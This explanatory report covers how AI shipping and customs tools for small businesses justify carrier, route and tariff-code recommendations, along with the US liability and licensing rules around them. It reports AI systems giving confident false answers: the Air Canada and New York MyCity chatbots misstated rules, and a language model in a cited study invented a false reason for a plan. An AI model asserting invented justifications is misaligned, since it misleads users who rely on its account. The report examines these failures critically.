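# Explaining AI shipping and customs recommendations to small-business users

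## What do these systems recommend, and who answers for a mistake?

AI shipping and customs tools use the details of an order or consignment to estimate its shipping cost and recommend how to send it and declare it at the border. Large companies employ logistics managers and customs specialists to make these decisions, but in a small firm the owner or an office manager usually makes them alongside other work, and may not know what a specialist would check. Small firms have adopted AI quickly, at least by vendors' counts. *SHIP.com Introduces AI Shipping Manager and Agentic Commerce Tools for Online Sellers* (2026), from the shipping platform Ship.com, cites a survey by the software marketplace Pax8 in which 61% of US small and midsized businesses reported actively using AI in the second quarter of 2026 and another 29% were experimenting with it.

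A recommendation normally comes with a rationale, which is everything the system shows the user to support the recommendation: the facts it used, the options it compared, its reasons, its uncertainty and its sources. A specialist can also check the recommendation against experience, but a small-business user has little else to judge it by.

### The decisions, and an example shipment

A hypothetical firm in Columbus, Ohio, sells phone accessories online. It is buying 2,000 packs of self-adhesive phone-screen film from a supplier in Shenzhen, China. The film is made of thermoplastic polyurethane (TPU), a flexible plastic. The invoice value is $6,000, or $3 a pack. The shipment weighs 180 kg, takes up 1.2 cubic metres and must reach Columbus within 35 days.

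The firm has to choose a lane and a carrier, the company that physically moves the goods. A lane is an origin and a destination, plus the route and mode of transport between them. Lanes might include air freight from Shenzhen, or a sea crossing to a US port followed by a truck journey. Each carrier serves only some lanes, so each choice limits the other.

The film also needs a customs code. Countries base their customs treatment of goods on a shared six-digit product code, the HS code. The United States extends it into the HTSUS code, in which the first eight digits set the duty rate and the last two are used for statistics. The code therefore affects the landed cost, which is the total of the purchase price, freight, insurance, duties, taxes and fees for goods delivered to the buyer's door. Somebody then has to make the customs filings. The main one is the entry, the declaration that legally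 brings goods into the country, and many importers pay a licensed customs broker to prepare and submit it.

Once the film is in Columbus, the firm sells it a pack or two at a time and chooses a parcel service, such as ground or express, for each order. A poor choice wastes a few dollars or delays the delivery, and the firm finds out within days. A wrong customs code can go unnoticed through a year of repeat orders and end in a debt to the government.

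### Advising, preparing and acting

Tools differ in how much they do after making a recommendation. Some only advise, and the user carries out the recommendation elsewhere. Others prepare a completed label or form for the user to approve. A tool acts when it buys the label or submits the form itself.

Ship.com's SHIP AI went live on 11 August 2026 and sits mostly in the middle of this range. According to Ship.com, it works out package details, chooses shipping options, corrects addresses, flags inconsistencies and prepares batches of orders for shipping. It shows the seller the cost before buying labels or insurance or topping up the account balance, and by default it needs the seller's approval. Sellers can opt in to more automation as their trust grows. The company also offers a connector built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI models to outside software. The connector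 gives the AI model Claude and other developers' applications access to more than 35 shipping functions, including rate quotes, labels and tracking. Ship.com's founder, Joe DiSorbo, says the first customers already use the connector inside their own AI applications.

All of this comes from a press release, and no outside test supports it. DiSorbo says that a batch of twenty orders, which could take a seller about 25 minutes by hand, can take less than a minute with SHIP AI, depending on how much automation the seller allows. That is a drop from about 75 seconds an order to under three, which is too little time to read a rationale. A seller who approves orders at that pace still controls the spending, but the approval is weak evidence that the seller has judged the choice. Ship.com promises to show the cost before purchase but does not mention showing reasons.

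SHIP AI, as announced, deals with parcels and not with customs codes, but other products do handle customs work. The logistics company Flexport announced a group of AI agents in February 2026 that it says will manage customs work and prepare claims for tariff refunds, as PYMNTS reported in *Flexport Debuts AI Tool to Streamline Tariff Refunds* (2026). TariffCenter.AI uses Claude to generate customs code suggestions, tariff rates and landed-cost estimates. The company tells users in its *Disclaimer* (2026) that it is not a licensed customs broker, that its output is informational only, and that they should not rely on it as the sole basis for a customs declaration, though a small firm may well have turned to the tool because it had nothing else to rely on.

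### The importer's liability

Under US customs law, the importer of record is responsible for the declaration. Section 1484 of Title 19 of the U.S. Code requires the importer of record to be the owner or purchaser of the goods, or a licensed customs broker designated by the owner, purchaser or consignee. A software company without a broker's licence cannot take the role on a customer's behalf. In the example, the Columbus firm is the purchaser and, unless it arranges otherwise, also the importer of record. It must use reasonable care and declare the goods' value, classification and rate of duty.

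Hiring a broker does not by itself relieve an importer of responsibility. Foley & Lardner's *Five Compliance Best Practices for … Being an Importer of Record* warns that many importers wrongly believe they can delegate everything to the broker. Under federal regulations in the eCFR, an importer who has paid the broker still owes the duty if the broker fails to pass it on.

Reasonable care has no complete definition. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that enforces these rules, publishes a checklist, reproduced by the broker Shapiro, but concedes in it that nobody can write a foolproof one for every import transaction. In September 2022, CBP collected the courts' examples of what can support a defence in ruling H290535, *Customs business and broker rules; HTSUS classification recommendations; disclaimers* (2022). An importer may ask CBP for a ruling before importing; consult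 a broker, a customs consultant, an accountant or an attorney; or use employees who know customs law. Even expert advice is not an automatic defence, and the importer must have given the expert full and accurate information. The list comes from a 1993 congressional report, so the absence of AI tools from it proves little. More tellingly, CBP decided in the same ruling that customers who merely relied on classification advice from the company in question, an unlicensed supplier, had not shown reasonable care. Relying on unlicensed software seems unlikely to be treated more favourably.

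U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Customs Modernization Act Record Keeping Requirements of Merchandise* explains that failure can delay the release of the goods and lead to penalties. Section 1592 of Title 19 of the U.S. Code sets the maximum penalties, which depend on how blameworthy the importer was, whether the government lost revenue, and whether the importer disclosed the violation before learning of a formal investigation (a "prior disclosure").

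| Degree of fault | Maximum if duty went unpaid | Maximum if no duty was lost | Maximum after prior disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Twice the lost duties, taxes and fees, or the goods' domestic value if lower | 20% of dutiable value | Interest on the unpaid amount |
| Gross negligence | Four times the lost duties, taxes and fees, or the goods' domestic value if lower | 40% of dutiable value | Interest on the unpaid amount |
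| Fraud | Domestic value of the goods | Domestic value of the goods | 100% of the lost duties, taxes and fees; 10% of dutiable value if none were lost |

To get the reduced penalty where duty went unpaid, the importer must also pay what it owes, either with the disclosure or within 30 days of CBP's calculation.

Suppose the Columbus firm accepts a wrong code whose duty rate is five percentage points too low. On $6,000 of film, it underpays by $300. It owes that $300 whether or not CBP imposes a penalty, and the cap on a penalty for negligence is $600. If it reorders every month for a year under the same code, the unpaid duty reaches $3,600 and the cap $7,200. If the wrong code instead carries the right rate, the cap for negligence is 20% of the dutiable value, or $1,200 on the first shipment if the dutiable value equals the invoice value. The maximum penalty can therefore be higher for an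 error that leaves no duty unpaid than for one that leaves $300 unpaid, so it would be misleading to tell the user that a code is safe because the duty comes out the same.

The statute exempts clerical errors and mistakes of fact unless they are part of a pattern of negligent conduct. An electronic system that unintentionally repeats one clerical error does not create such a pattern. A mistyped digit might qualify as a clerical error, but a misreading of the tariff is harder to describe as one, even when software made the mistake.

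The burden of proof gives the rationale some legal weight. In a negligence case, the government has to prove the false statement or omission, and the importer then has to prove that negligence did not cause it. A firm has evidence to show the court if it kept the product facts, the alternatives and the sources behind its code, rather than only the ten-digit number.

Enforcement has also tightened during 2026. An executive order of 3 June, "Strengthening Customs Enforcement", directs CBP to strengthen importer requirements and distinguishes more sharply between US and foreign importers of record, according to Morgan Lewis' *Customs crackdown preparing for heightened enforcement* (2026). Kroll's *The Rules Just Changed* lists among the effects higher penalties and demands for product-level data such as material composition and production methods. Since 18 September, CBP may immediately void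 an importer's number if the details on Form 5106, the form that registers an importer, are inaccurate or incomplete. Clark Hill's *CBP Announces Enhanced Importer of Record Verification Program* (2026) notes that this in effect bars the firm from importing. A small firm that lets a tool fill in its registration could lose access to its goods over an error unrelated to them.

### What an unlicensed tool may do

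The law also limits the provider. Only a licensed broker may conduct "customs business" for someone else, and anyone who intentionally does so without a licence can face a monetary penalty for each transaction. On 16 January 2026, CBP applied this rule to an AI product in ruling HQ H350722, which the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg calls the agency's most comprehensive to date on the legal limits of AI in customs business. The ruling concerned an unnamed foreign company that had no broker's licence and sold importers four services through its online platform.

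The platform introduced importers to independent brokers, who made the entries. CBP allowed this because the company took no part in deciding what information the broker needed or in sending it to CBP. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that the company may not act as an intermediary when the importer and broker sign a power of attorney, and that it could break a separate rule if its fee depends on the entry the broker files. Finn (2026), in *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI*, warns that client information a broker types into the platform's chat could reach an unlicensed party, because the chat runs on the company's own infrastructure. Importers may share their own data there freely.

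CBP ruled against the company's document scanner, which used optical character recognition to read shipping papers, pick out the data that an entry requires and pre-fill a form. CBP treats selecting that data as part of preparing the entry, whether a person or a program does it. Diaz Trade Law's *Even AI Needs A License* (2026) points out that licensing a scanner from another company without a broker's license would not have helped. CBP also held that only a licensed broker may complete and submit Form 5106 on another party's behalf. According to Finn, the agency had never said so explicitly before.

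The AI classification tool suggested codes after a user typed in facts such as the product's name, material and end use. CBP held that suggesting codes of up to six digits is not customs business. Suggesting eight- or ten-digit codes is customs business when the suggestions go to customers who have engaged a broker through the same platform, because the tool is then directing both customer and broker in how to prepare the entry. Accounts of the ruling differ slightly on the six-digit permission. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg ties it to general information with no connection to an actual or intended import, while the passage that Diaz Trade Law quotes depends only on the number of digits. H290535 supports the broader reading, since CBP wrote there that it has consistently permitted six-digit classification because a six-digit code is "insufficient for entry".

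The six-digit limit makes it harder to explain costs, because duty rates attach to the eight-digit code. An unlicensed tool that stops at six digits cannot tell the Columbus firm the duty rate on its film, or the exact landed cost, unless every eight-digit code under the six-digit one has the same rate. It could show the lowest and highest of those rates and refer the firm to a broker for the rest. None of the published accounts of the ruling discusses a tool that does this.

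Explaining why a code applies raises a similar problem. In older rulings, CBP let unlicensed firms give general advice on customs policies and procedures, but not specific advice on how to classify an item that will be the subject of a particular entry. The most helpful explanation would be specific, such as why a film with a particular polymer and adhesive belongs under one eight-digit code and not its neighbour, but it would also look most like a broker's work. This limit does not apply to a licensed provider or a tool that a licensed broker runs, though the broker must also do some checking. *AI in customs brokerage*, an article by the vendor TariffLens, quotes CBP as warning that a broker who relies solely on AI output is likely failing to exercise responsible supervision.

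An unlicensed tool can gather the facts about a small firm's product and narrow the classification to six digits, but a broker then has to finish it. The broker will read the tool's rationale as well as the user, so it needs to record what the user told the tool, because the broker's answer can be only as accurate as those facts.

### Whether a disclaimer changes the answer

Most of these tools carry a notice that their output is advisory. U.S. Customs and Border Protection considered a similar notice in a 2022 ruling, H290535. Hampton Products International, a California supplier of packaged consumer goods, gave its retail customers the HTSUS codes for products they were about to import. It told them that the codes were advisory only and that their own compliance teams had to verify them, which those teams did. It also proposed a stronger notice that disclaimed any endorsement and told customers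 to consult a broker. The agency found that Hampton was conducting customs business without a licence despite the notice, and that the stronger wording would not change this, because Hampton was supplying specific codes for specific goods that would soon be the subject of an entry.

CBP said a 2017 case was different. In that case, an unlicensed company had compiled a database of codes for general, educational and planning purposes, with a disclaimer that a licensed broker was responsible for classifying any actual entry. This was lawful as long as the company meaningfully put the disclaimer into practice.

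Commentators differ on how much a disclaimer matters under the 2026 ruling. Green Worldwide's *CBP Defines Limits of Unlicensed Digital Platforms in Ruling HQ H350722* (2026) states that disclaimers do not change the outcome when a tool gives ten-digit codes for goods that someone intends to import. Finn sees some room for a tool that offers only general guidance, runs independently of any broker service and includes a meaningful disclaimer. The two readings are compatible if the 2022 reasoning still holds, since a disclaimer can then confirm that a tool offers only general information but cannot turn advice about a particular shipment into general information. A user who types in "2,000 packs of TPU film, Shenzhen to Columbus" is asking about a particular shipment.

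Neither ruling uses a disclaimer to protect the user. The licensing rule penalises the provider, but the importer still owes the duty and must show reasonable care. A warning to verify the code may even count against the importer later if the importer ignored it.

### When an organisation's own chatbot is wrong

In a case outside customs, a Canadian tribunal held the organisation that deployed a chatbot liable for a customer's loss. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of CA$1,630.36 and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

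In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people, and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on a page linked in the chatbot's answer. Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. He found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

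The decision is a limited precedent because, as Business Law Today points out, it does not come from a court. It also did not settle what a well-drafted disclaimer would have achieved, because Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never produced in evidence. The link is the detail most relevant to shipping tools, because a rationale can cite a real, official page that contradicts the recommendation, and a user who trusts the summary will not find out. Rivers thought it reasonable for a consumer to trust the airline's chatbot, but an importer who trusted a tool in the same way would have trouble calling that reasonable care.

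New York City released its MyCity chatbot in the autumn of 2023 to help business owners check local rules. Journalists at The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024 and found that it confidently gave wrong answers. It told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips, and it told shops they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage. Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, had alluded to the Air Canada case on a panel and said "That can't happen to government" (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active*, 2024).

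The city kept the chatbot running but added a warning not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. It also improved some answers and appeared to narrow the questions the bot would take. By January 2026 visitors had to accept the bot's limitations before using it. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, then called the bot "functionally unusable", put its cost at around half a million dollars and promised to end it. The city had taken it down by 4 February, and in July City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed that it was gone. For about two years, a shop owner who asked the bot about tips was protected mainly by a notice to check the answer elsewhere.

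The European Union's AI Act is unlikely to fill this gap for shipping tools. Its strictest requirements, including risk management and human oversight, apply to listed high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring of individuals and border control of people. Choosing a carrier or a customs code for a company's goods is not on that list. For these tools, the Act generally requires only that the provider of a system that deals directly with people make sure they know it is an AI system, unless that is obvious. A small importer in the EU can therefore expect to learn that software produced the advice, but the Act gives it no general right to know the reasons for a route or a code.

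## Why this carrier and this route rather than another?

To recommend a carrier or lane, a tool typically collects quotes, removes the options that break a constraint, scores the rest on cost, time and reliability, and ranks them. The tool can show the result of each step, and an owner can check it without a background in logistics. Vendors keep releasing products for this work, such as MG Ship's module for AI route optimisation and carrier selection, which Daws (2026) reported in *MG Ship adds AI route optimisation as logistics returns accelerate*.

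Suppose the Columbus firm's tool finds three ways to move the film. All the figures are invented.

| Option | Quote | Scheduled arrival | Risk of missing day 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air freight | $1,150 | Day 9 | Negligible |
| Shared ocean container | $620 | Day 32 | One in three, by 5 days on average |
| Slower ocean service | $480 | Day 41 | Certain |

### From quotes to a ranking

For each quote, the tool can show the carrier, the expiry date, the charges included and the shipment details behind the price, which the owner can check against the supplier's packing list. Air carriers commonly charge for the actual weight or the volumetric weight, whichever is greater, counting one kilogram of volumetric weight for every 6,000 cubic centimetres. The film takes up 1.2 cubic metres, so its volumetric weight is 200 kg, and an air quote based on its actual 180 kg is probably too low. The owner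 should also see which carriers the tool got quotes from, because a ranking of two carriers' prices doesn't cover the whole market. Any quote may change before booking.

Next, the tool removes the slower ocean service because it arrives after day 35. The tool should list each removed option and the limit it broke. Otherwise, the owner cannot tell that a $480 service existed, or notice that a mistyped deadline removed it.

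Scoring is harder to check, because the tool has to combine dollars, days and probabilities. One common method marks each option on cost, speed and reliability, then takes a weighted average. Suppose the cost mark is the lowest price divided by the option's price, the speed mark is the shortest time divided by the option's time, and the reliability mark is the chance of arriving by day 35. With weights of 50% for cost, 30% for speed and 20% for reliability, air scores 0.77 and the shared container 0.72. With the same quotes but weights of 70%, 15% and 15%, air scores 0.68 and the container 0.84. Few owners could say whether speed deserves 30% or 15%, so showing them the weights is honest but doesn't help them much.

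The alternative is to convert everything into money. Suppose the firm loses $60 for each day the film is late, because it would have sold ten packs a day at a margin of $6. The expected cost of the shared container is then:

$620 + (1/3 × 5 days × $60) = $720

Air costs $1,150, $430 more than the container, so the tool ranks the container first. It should show that difference as well as the ranking. If the difference were $5, the owner could reasonably choose either option on a hunch.

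### The break-even point

The $60 is the least certain number in this calculation because it is a guess about the firm's own sales. The tool can calculate its break-even point, the value at which a different option becomes the better one. Air costs $530 more than the container, and the container is an average of 5/3 days late, counting the two-thirds of trips that arrive on time. The break-even point is therefore $530 divided by 5/3, or $318 per day late.

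Air is therefore better only if a day's delay costs the firm more than about $318, the margin on 53 packs. An owner who sells ten packs a day can tell immediately whether it does, even with no knowledge of shipping.

Break-even points also show which inputs are worth checking. At $60 a day, even a container certain to arrive five days late would cost $920, still $230 less than air, so the owner does not need to worry about the accuracy of the one-in-three estimate. At $250 a day, air would become the better choice once the chance of delay passed 42%, so it would be worth asking where the estimate came from.

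The calculation assumes that each late day costs the same, which is not always true. If the film were for a retailer who could cancel the order on day 36, the firm would lose the whole amount at once. A one-in-three chance of losing $2,000 is an expected loss of about $667, which raises the expected cost of the container to $1,287 and makes air cheaper. With those odds, air is cheaper whenever the possible loss is more than $1,590. The tool should ask which kind of loss the firm faces before it calculates anything.

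### Hard limits and assumed preferences

The firm specified that the film must arrive within 35 days, and the tool applied that deadline in two ways. It treated the deadline as a hard limit when it removed the slower ocean service. It then kept a container option that misses the deadline one time in three, and added a cost for the lateness. Both treatments are defensible, but the owner may have meant something stricter. If the owner wants a 95% chance of arrival by day 35, only air freight qualifies.

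Some limits are hard. If the firm added power banks to the order, international rules would bar them from travelling as cargo on passenger aircraft, however much the firm paid, because they count as lithium-ion batteries packed on their own. A customer's deadline is hard if the contract makes it so, though the customer may agree to move it. Other limits are only the tool's preferences, such as considering only carriers with online tracking, avoiding routes that change ships, or valuing a day's delay at $60. The tool should label each limit with its origin (a law, the carrier, the user or a default setting) and let the user change those set by the user or by default.

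The rationale should also point out which constraints are binding, meaning that relaxing them would change the recommendation. The deadline is binding here because the $480 service would become the cheapest choice if the firm could wait until day 45. A carrier's 500 kg weight limit would not be binding on a 180 kg shipment, and mentioning it would only make the rationale longer.

Owners may not know their own preferences until they see the trade-offs. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) studied this problem with a simplified version of a San Francisco task, assigning ten schools to three possible start times. Language models played principals, parents and other stakeholders, each with a hidden scoring rule for judging schedules, in nearly 3,500 conversations with AI systems that could build and solve a scheduling model. The systems reached the stakeholder's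 best schedule in 65% of full conversations but only 17% of single exchanges, even when the simulated stakeholder tried to give all the relevant information at the start. The stakeholders were software, so the percentages may not carry over to people. Still, the result supports showing the Columbus owner a first comparison and then asking what a delay would cost, instead of asking for every preference on an opening form.

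### Answering "why not the other one?"

An owner who doubts a recommendation usually has another option in mind. A contrastive explanation addresses that doubt by giving the reason for choosing one option over a named alternative. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) cites a 2019 survey by Miller that called the contrastive nature of explanations perhaps the most important lesson the social sciences offer designers of explainable systems.

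For the film, a contrastive explanation could read: "Air would arrive about 23 days sooner but costs $530 more. At $60 per late day, the risk of delay adds about $100 to the cost of sea freight, so the shared container is $430 cheaper overall. Air is the better choice if a late day costs you more than $318." This gives the owner the alternative, the differences in time and money, and the late-day cost above which the recommendation would change. "We chose this carrier for its excellent balance of cost and reliability" includes none of this information and could describe any carrier on the list.

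When people ask why a tool recommended an option, they often don't say what they are comparing it with. "Why by sea?" might mean "why not by air?" or "why not wait and combine this with next month's order?" The same 2026 paper found no earlier research on how well language models' guesses about the missing alternative match people's. A shipping tool can avoid guessing by putting a "compare with this" button beside every option, including the removed ones.

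The tool also has to find out whether the alternative is impossible, worse or just as good. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) does this with an optimisation solver, a program that searches for the best plan within a set of constraints. Applied to shipping, when the owner asks "why not air?", the tool would add two requirements to the original problem: the film must go by air, and the plan must score at least as well as the recommended one. The solver would then look for a plan that meets every requirement.

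If it finds one, the owner's alternative is as good as the recommendation. If it finds none, it identifies a minimal set of conflicting requirements, where dropping any one would remove that conflict. If the set includes the requirement to match the recommended plan's score, the alternative is possible but worse; otherwise, the alternative breaks a hard limit. Air freight for the film would be possible but worse, while the slower ocean service would be impossible as long as day 35 stayed a hard limit.

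A language model without this check may invent a reason. Lera-Leri and colleagues gave one a student's degree plan and asked why the plan did not put a programming course in semester 3. The model answered that moving the course there would violate the prerequisites of later courses, but the move would have broken no rule and produced an equally good plan. The question implied there was a reason, and the model produced a false one. A shipping tool could make the same mistake when two carriers tie on price and reliability. It should tell the owner that either carrier will do, because an invented reason would lead them to reject a good one.

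### When no option meets the request

Suppose the owner asks for delivery by day 20 for less than $600. Air meets the date and the slower ocean service meets the budget, but no option meets both. A poor tool might recommend air without mentioning that it exceeds the budget, or reply only that it found no results.

A better response states the conflict and the smallest change that would resolve it, which is either raising the budget to $1,150 or moving the date to day 41. The owner can then decide which limit matters less. The tool should not offer to relax a legal limit, so if the owner asks to send power banks on a passenger flight, it should suggest a different method of transport rather than a bigger budget.

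A request may contain more than one conflict. Lera-Leri and colleagues note that the same problem can have many minimal sets of clashing constraints, and that standard solvers return one of them, which is not always the smallest. An owner who raises the budget after the first message might learn that the carrier does not collect from the supplier's district. Before suggesting a change, the tool should rerun the search with that change to confirm that an option exists.

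### Why feature-importance scores seldom help

Many tools use machine learning to predict delays, and developers often explain these predictions with feature-importance scores, which divide a prediction among its inputs. SHAP, a widely used method, starts from an average prediction and measures how much the prediction changes as each input is added. The order can affect the results, so SHAP averages over the possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between the average prediction and the one being explained.

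For the shared container, the result might start from 20%, the average risk of delay across past shipments. The month of departure adds 9 percentage points, a change of ships on the way adds 7, and the carrier's record subtracts 3, which gives a 33% risk of delay.

The owner now knows what raised the prediction, but not what to do about it. The firm cannot change the month when it needs the film. A direct sailing would not necessarily cut the risk by the 7 points assigned to changing ships, because the score reflects how the model uses its data, not what causes delays. Routes with a change of ships may also use busier ports, which could explain some of the delays. The scores also leave out the price of air freight and the cost of a late day, and the choice depends on both.

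Feature-importance scores can reveal a wrong input. If "hazardous cargo" is listed as a major reason for the predicted delay, an owner who knows the film is not hazardous can correct the record. The scores can also help a developer see why a model performs badly. For the owner's decision, rerunning the comparison with a change the firm can make is more useful. If the supplier can ship a week earlier, and this cuts the risk of missing day 35 to 12% while the average delay stays at five days, the container's expected cost falls from $720 to $656. The owner can then ask whether the supplier would charge more than $64 to ship early.

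### Language models as interpreters

A tool can compare three options with simple arithmetic. It needs a solver when there are many more combinations, such as when a firm has to split dozens of orders among several carriers and departure dates. A solver doesn't give a readable reason for its plan, and since 2023 researchers have used language models to make such plans easier to question.

*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) describes Microsoft's OptiGuide, an early example that uses a language model to turn a user's question into computer code. A solver then finds the best plan for the changed problem, and the language model puts the result into plain English. In one example, a user asked what would happen if a coffee company stopped shipping from one supplier to one roastery. The language model added a constraint that set those shipments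 to zero, and OptiGuide compared the new plan and its cost with the old ones. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes the same general approach of turning a what-if question into a small change to the original mathematical model.

The solver's arithmetic is dependable, so the main risk is in translating the user's question into code. On five test problems, OptiGuide with GPT-4 averaged 93% accuracy when its instructions included examples of the same type of question. With examples of other types only, the best result was 84%, and with no examples it was 59%. Li and colleagues also saw code that ran without an error message but was completely wrong. Some questions were themselves ambiguous. For example, a request to move a delivery 15 days "earlier" could mean earlier than today, than the planned date or than the deadline. A tool can reduce this risk by restating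 the question before it answers, for example "comparing air freight for all 2,000 packs with the shared container", so that the owner can correct a misunderstanding.

Later systems did better on their own developers' tests. *Decision Information Meets Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that changes the mathematical model, checks the new code, and explains both the change and its effect on the result. The developers tested it on 30 problems with ten questions each. Using GPT-4-Turbo with one example in the instructions, it reached the correct result for 95% of the questions, compared with 69% for OptiGuide and 88% for the language model alone. Specialists who did not know which system had written each explanation rated the new system's explanations 9.35 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.05 for OptiGuide's.

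Those quality scores cover only the questions that a system answered correctly, so they do not show how convincing its wrong answers were. The raters were also experts in operations research (the mathematics of planning), and a small-business owner might want something else from an explanation. In the paper's example, an airline limits the number of aircraft of two types, and its costs rise from $200,000 to $215,000. The explanation gives that increase clearly, but then rates the impact at about 8 out of 10 and supports the rating with a count of the edits to the mathematical model. An owner can use the $15,000 figure, but the rating and the edit count only make a 7.5% cost increase look more precisely measured.

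Lera-Leri and colleagues measured how many of the relevant constraints an explanation mentions, which is a narrower test. For each of two scheduling problems, they compared 65 pairs of explanations written by GPT-4o. One prompt listed the clashing constraints in words, and the other also showed how they were connected. Including the connections raised the share of constraints mentioned from 64% to 84% for degree plans, and from 69% to 85% for project schedules. With fewer than five constraints, the model mentioned them all even without the connections, and many small shipments are probably that simple.

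The explanations were hard to read. A standard formula estimated that readers would need nearly 21 years of formal education for the degree-plan explanations and nearly 16 for the project explanations. Lera-Leri and colleagues chose not to calculate how much worse the user's alternative would be, reasoning that people do not want numerical comparisons in explanations. That may suit a student choosing courses, but an owner who asks "why not air?" needs the $430 figure.

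General-purpose chatbots can also attempt these problems by writing their own code. Drossman and colleagues found that the chatbots sometimes listed possibilities instead of using a solver, or made modelling errors that did not show in the answer. Systems with purpose-built tools did better, although the gap narrowed from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. *OptiChat* (2025), a system for people such as logistics coordinators, combines ready-made functions with newly written code. Most questions about a small firm's shipping choices concern a different carrier, date, budget or cost of delay, and a vendor can build and test a fixed function for each.

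### Checking the carrier itself

A low price and a good delivery record do not show that a carrier is properly registered, insured and safe. The owner can skip checking this for a national parcel service, but it is worth checking for an unfamiliar company, such as the trucking firm that takes the film from the port to Columbus.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates interstate trucking in the United States, publishes records that anyone can search by a company's USDOT number. The owner can check that the registration is active, that the name matches the one on the quote, and that the carrier has insurance on file. The records also show inspections, crashes and any safety rating, though many carriers have never received one. For a shared container, the Federal Maritime Commission lists the licensed or registered companies that sell space on ships they do not operate.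 A tool can gather all this, but it should show the date of each record and link to the original.

The liability insurance that trucking companies must carry covers injuries and damage they cause to others, but generally doesn't pay for lost cargo. An owner who sees "insured" in a rationale may assume the $6,000 of film is covered. The tool should show what the policy covers and up to what amount, or suggest asking the carrier for a certificate of cargo insurance.

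Small firms often book trucks through a freight broker, which arranges the transport but doesn't carry the goods. (Customs brokerage is a different business.) In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether an injured person can sue a freight broker for choosing an unsafe carrier. Shawn Montgomery lost part of his leg in 2017 when a truck hit his tractor-trailer on an Illinois highway. The broker C.H. Robinson had hired the truck's carrier, which had a "conditional" federal safety rating, according to Nilan Johnson Lewis' *Supreme Court Opens Freight Brokers to Negligent-Hiring Claims* (2026). This rating means that the regulator found weaknesses in the carrier's safety management but still allows it to operate. A tool that checks only for an active registration would therefore accept such a carrier.

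On 14 May 2026, the Court ruled unanimously for Montgomery. Lower courts had disagreed about whether a 1994 federal law that deregulated trucking blocks state negligent-hiring claims against brokers. The Court held that it does not, because the law has a safety exception, as Hanson Bridgett's *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds Negligent-Hiring Claims Against Freight Brokers Survive FAAAA Preemption* (2026) explains. The Court did not find C.H. Robinson negligent. It sent the case back to the appeals court, and Montgomery still has to prove his claim.

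Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, called the case "close" and suggested that brokers who vet carriers reasonably can limit their liability. What counts as reasonable is less clear. Brokers must use federally registered carriers, but Kavanaugh noted that federal rules set few standards for how brokers assess a carrier's safety, according to Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Holds Negligent Hiring Claims Against Freight Brokers*. Crowell & Moring's *Bad Match, Big Consequences* (2026) advises brokers to set a carrier selection policy and document their vetting. A broker that uses AI to choose carriers now has a legal reason to keep the safety records behind each choice, and could show them to the customer.

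The ruling gives less help to a firm whose goods arrive late. Crowell & Moring notes that federal law still blocks state-law claims about brokers' prices, routes and services when the claims are unrelated to safety. If a broker's software picks an unreliable trucking company and the film reaches Columbus a week late, the firm will probably have to rely on its contract with the broker. The ruling also does not settle whether a software company that ranks carriers but does not arrange transport owes a similar duty of care.

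## How can a non-expert check a customs recommendation?

An owner can check a shipping recommendation against facts they already know, such as how many packs they sell in a day. A customs code is harder to check because it depends on legal definitions that few owners have read, so they can't spot a wrong code just by looking at it. But the owner knows the product, or can ask the supplier about it, and the choice between two codes often depends on an ordinary fact, such as what the goods are made of or how firmly they stick. If the rationale includes the facts that decided the code, the owner can check them and take the legal questions to someone qualified.

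### How classification works

An HS code goes from general to specific. In 3919.90, the first two digits are the chapter (39, plastics). The first four are the heading, which covers self-adhesive plates, sheets, film and other flat shapes of plastics. All six are the subheading, which covers everything in the heading except narrow rolls.

Classification starts with facts about the product. The Columbus firm's film is made of TPU, has an adhesive side, and comes cut to fit a phone, with rounded corners. Buyers use it to protect the screen. Words like "HD" or "premium" on the packaging don't affect the classification.

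The classifier then looks for headings whose wording could cover the product. For the film, these include 3919; 3920 and 3921, for other plastic sheets and film; 3926, for other articles of plastics; and 8517, for telephones and their parts.

A non-expert can then check the notes that open each section and chapter of the tariff. These notes are part of the law, and they can define a word in a heading or move goods to another part of the tariff. For example, Note 10 to Chapter 39 limits headings 3920 and 3921 to sheets and film that are uncut or cut into plain rectangles, which excludes a film with rounded corners. A section note in USITC's *Harmonized Tariff Schedule of the United States* (2015), an edition of the official US tariff, moves plastic goods to Chapter 49 (printed matter) if the printing on them is more than incidental to their main use. The note exempts heading 3919, so whether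 a film with a picture on it belongs in Chapter 39 or Chapter 49 may depend on whether it counts as self-adhesive.

The World Customs Organization, which maintains the HS, also publishes a commentary called the Explanatory Notes. CBP relies on them to interpret headings, although they are not part of the US statute.

Six General Rules of Interpretation set the order of the reasoning:

1. The wording of the headings and the section and chapter notes decide the heading. The later rules help when these do not settle it.
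2. A heading can include unfinished or unassembled goods, and mixtures of materials.
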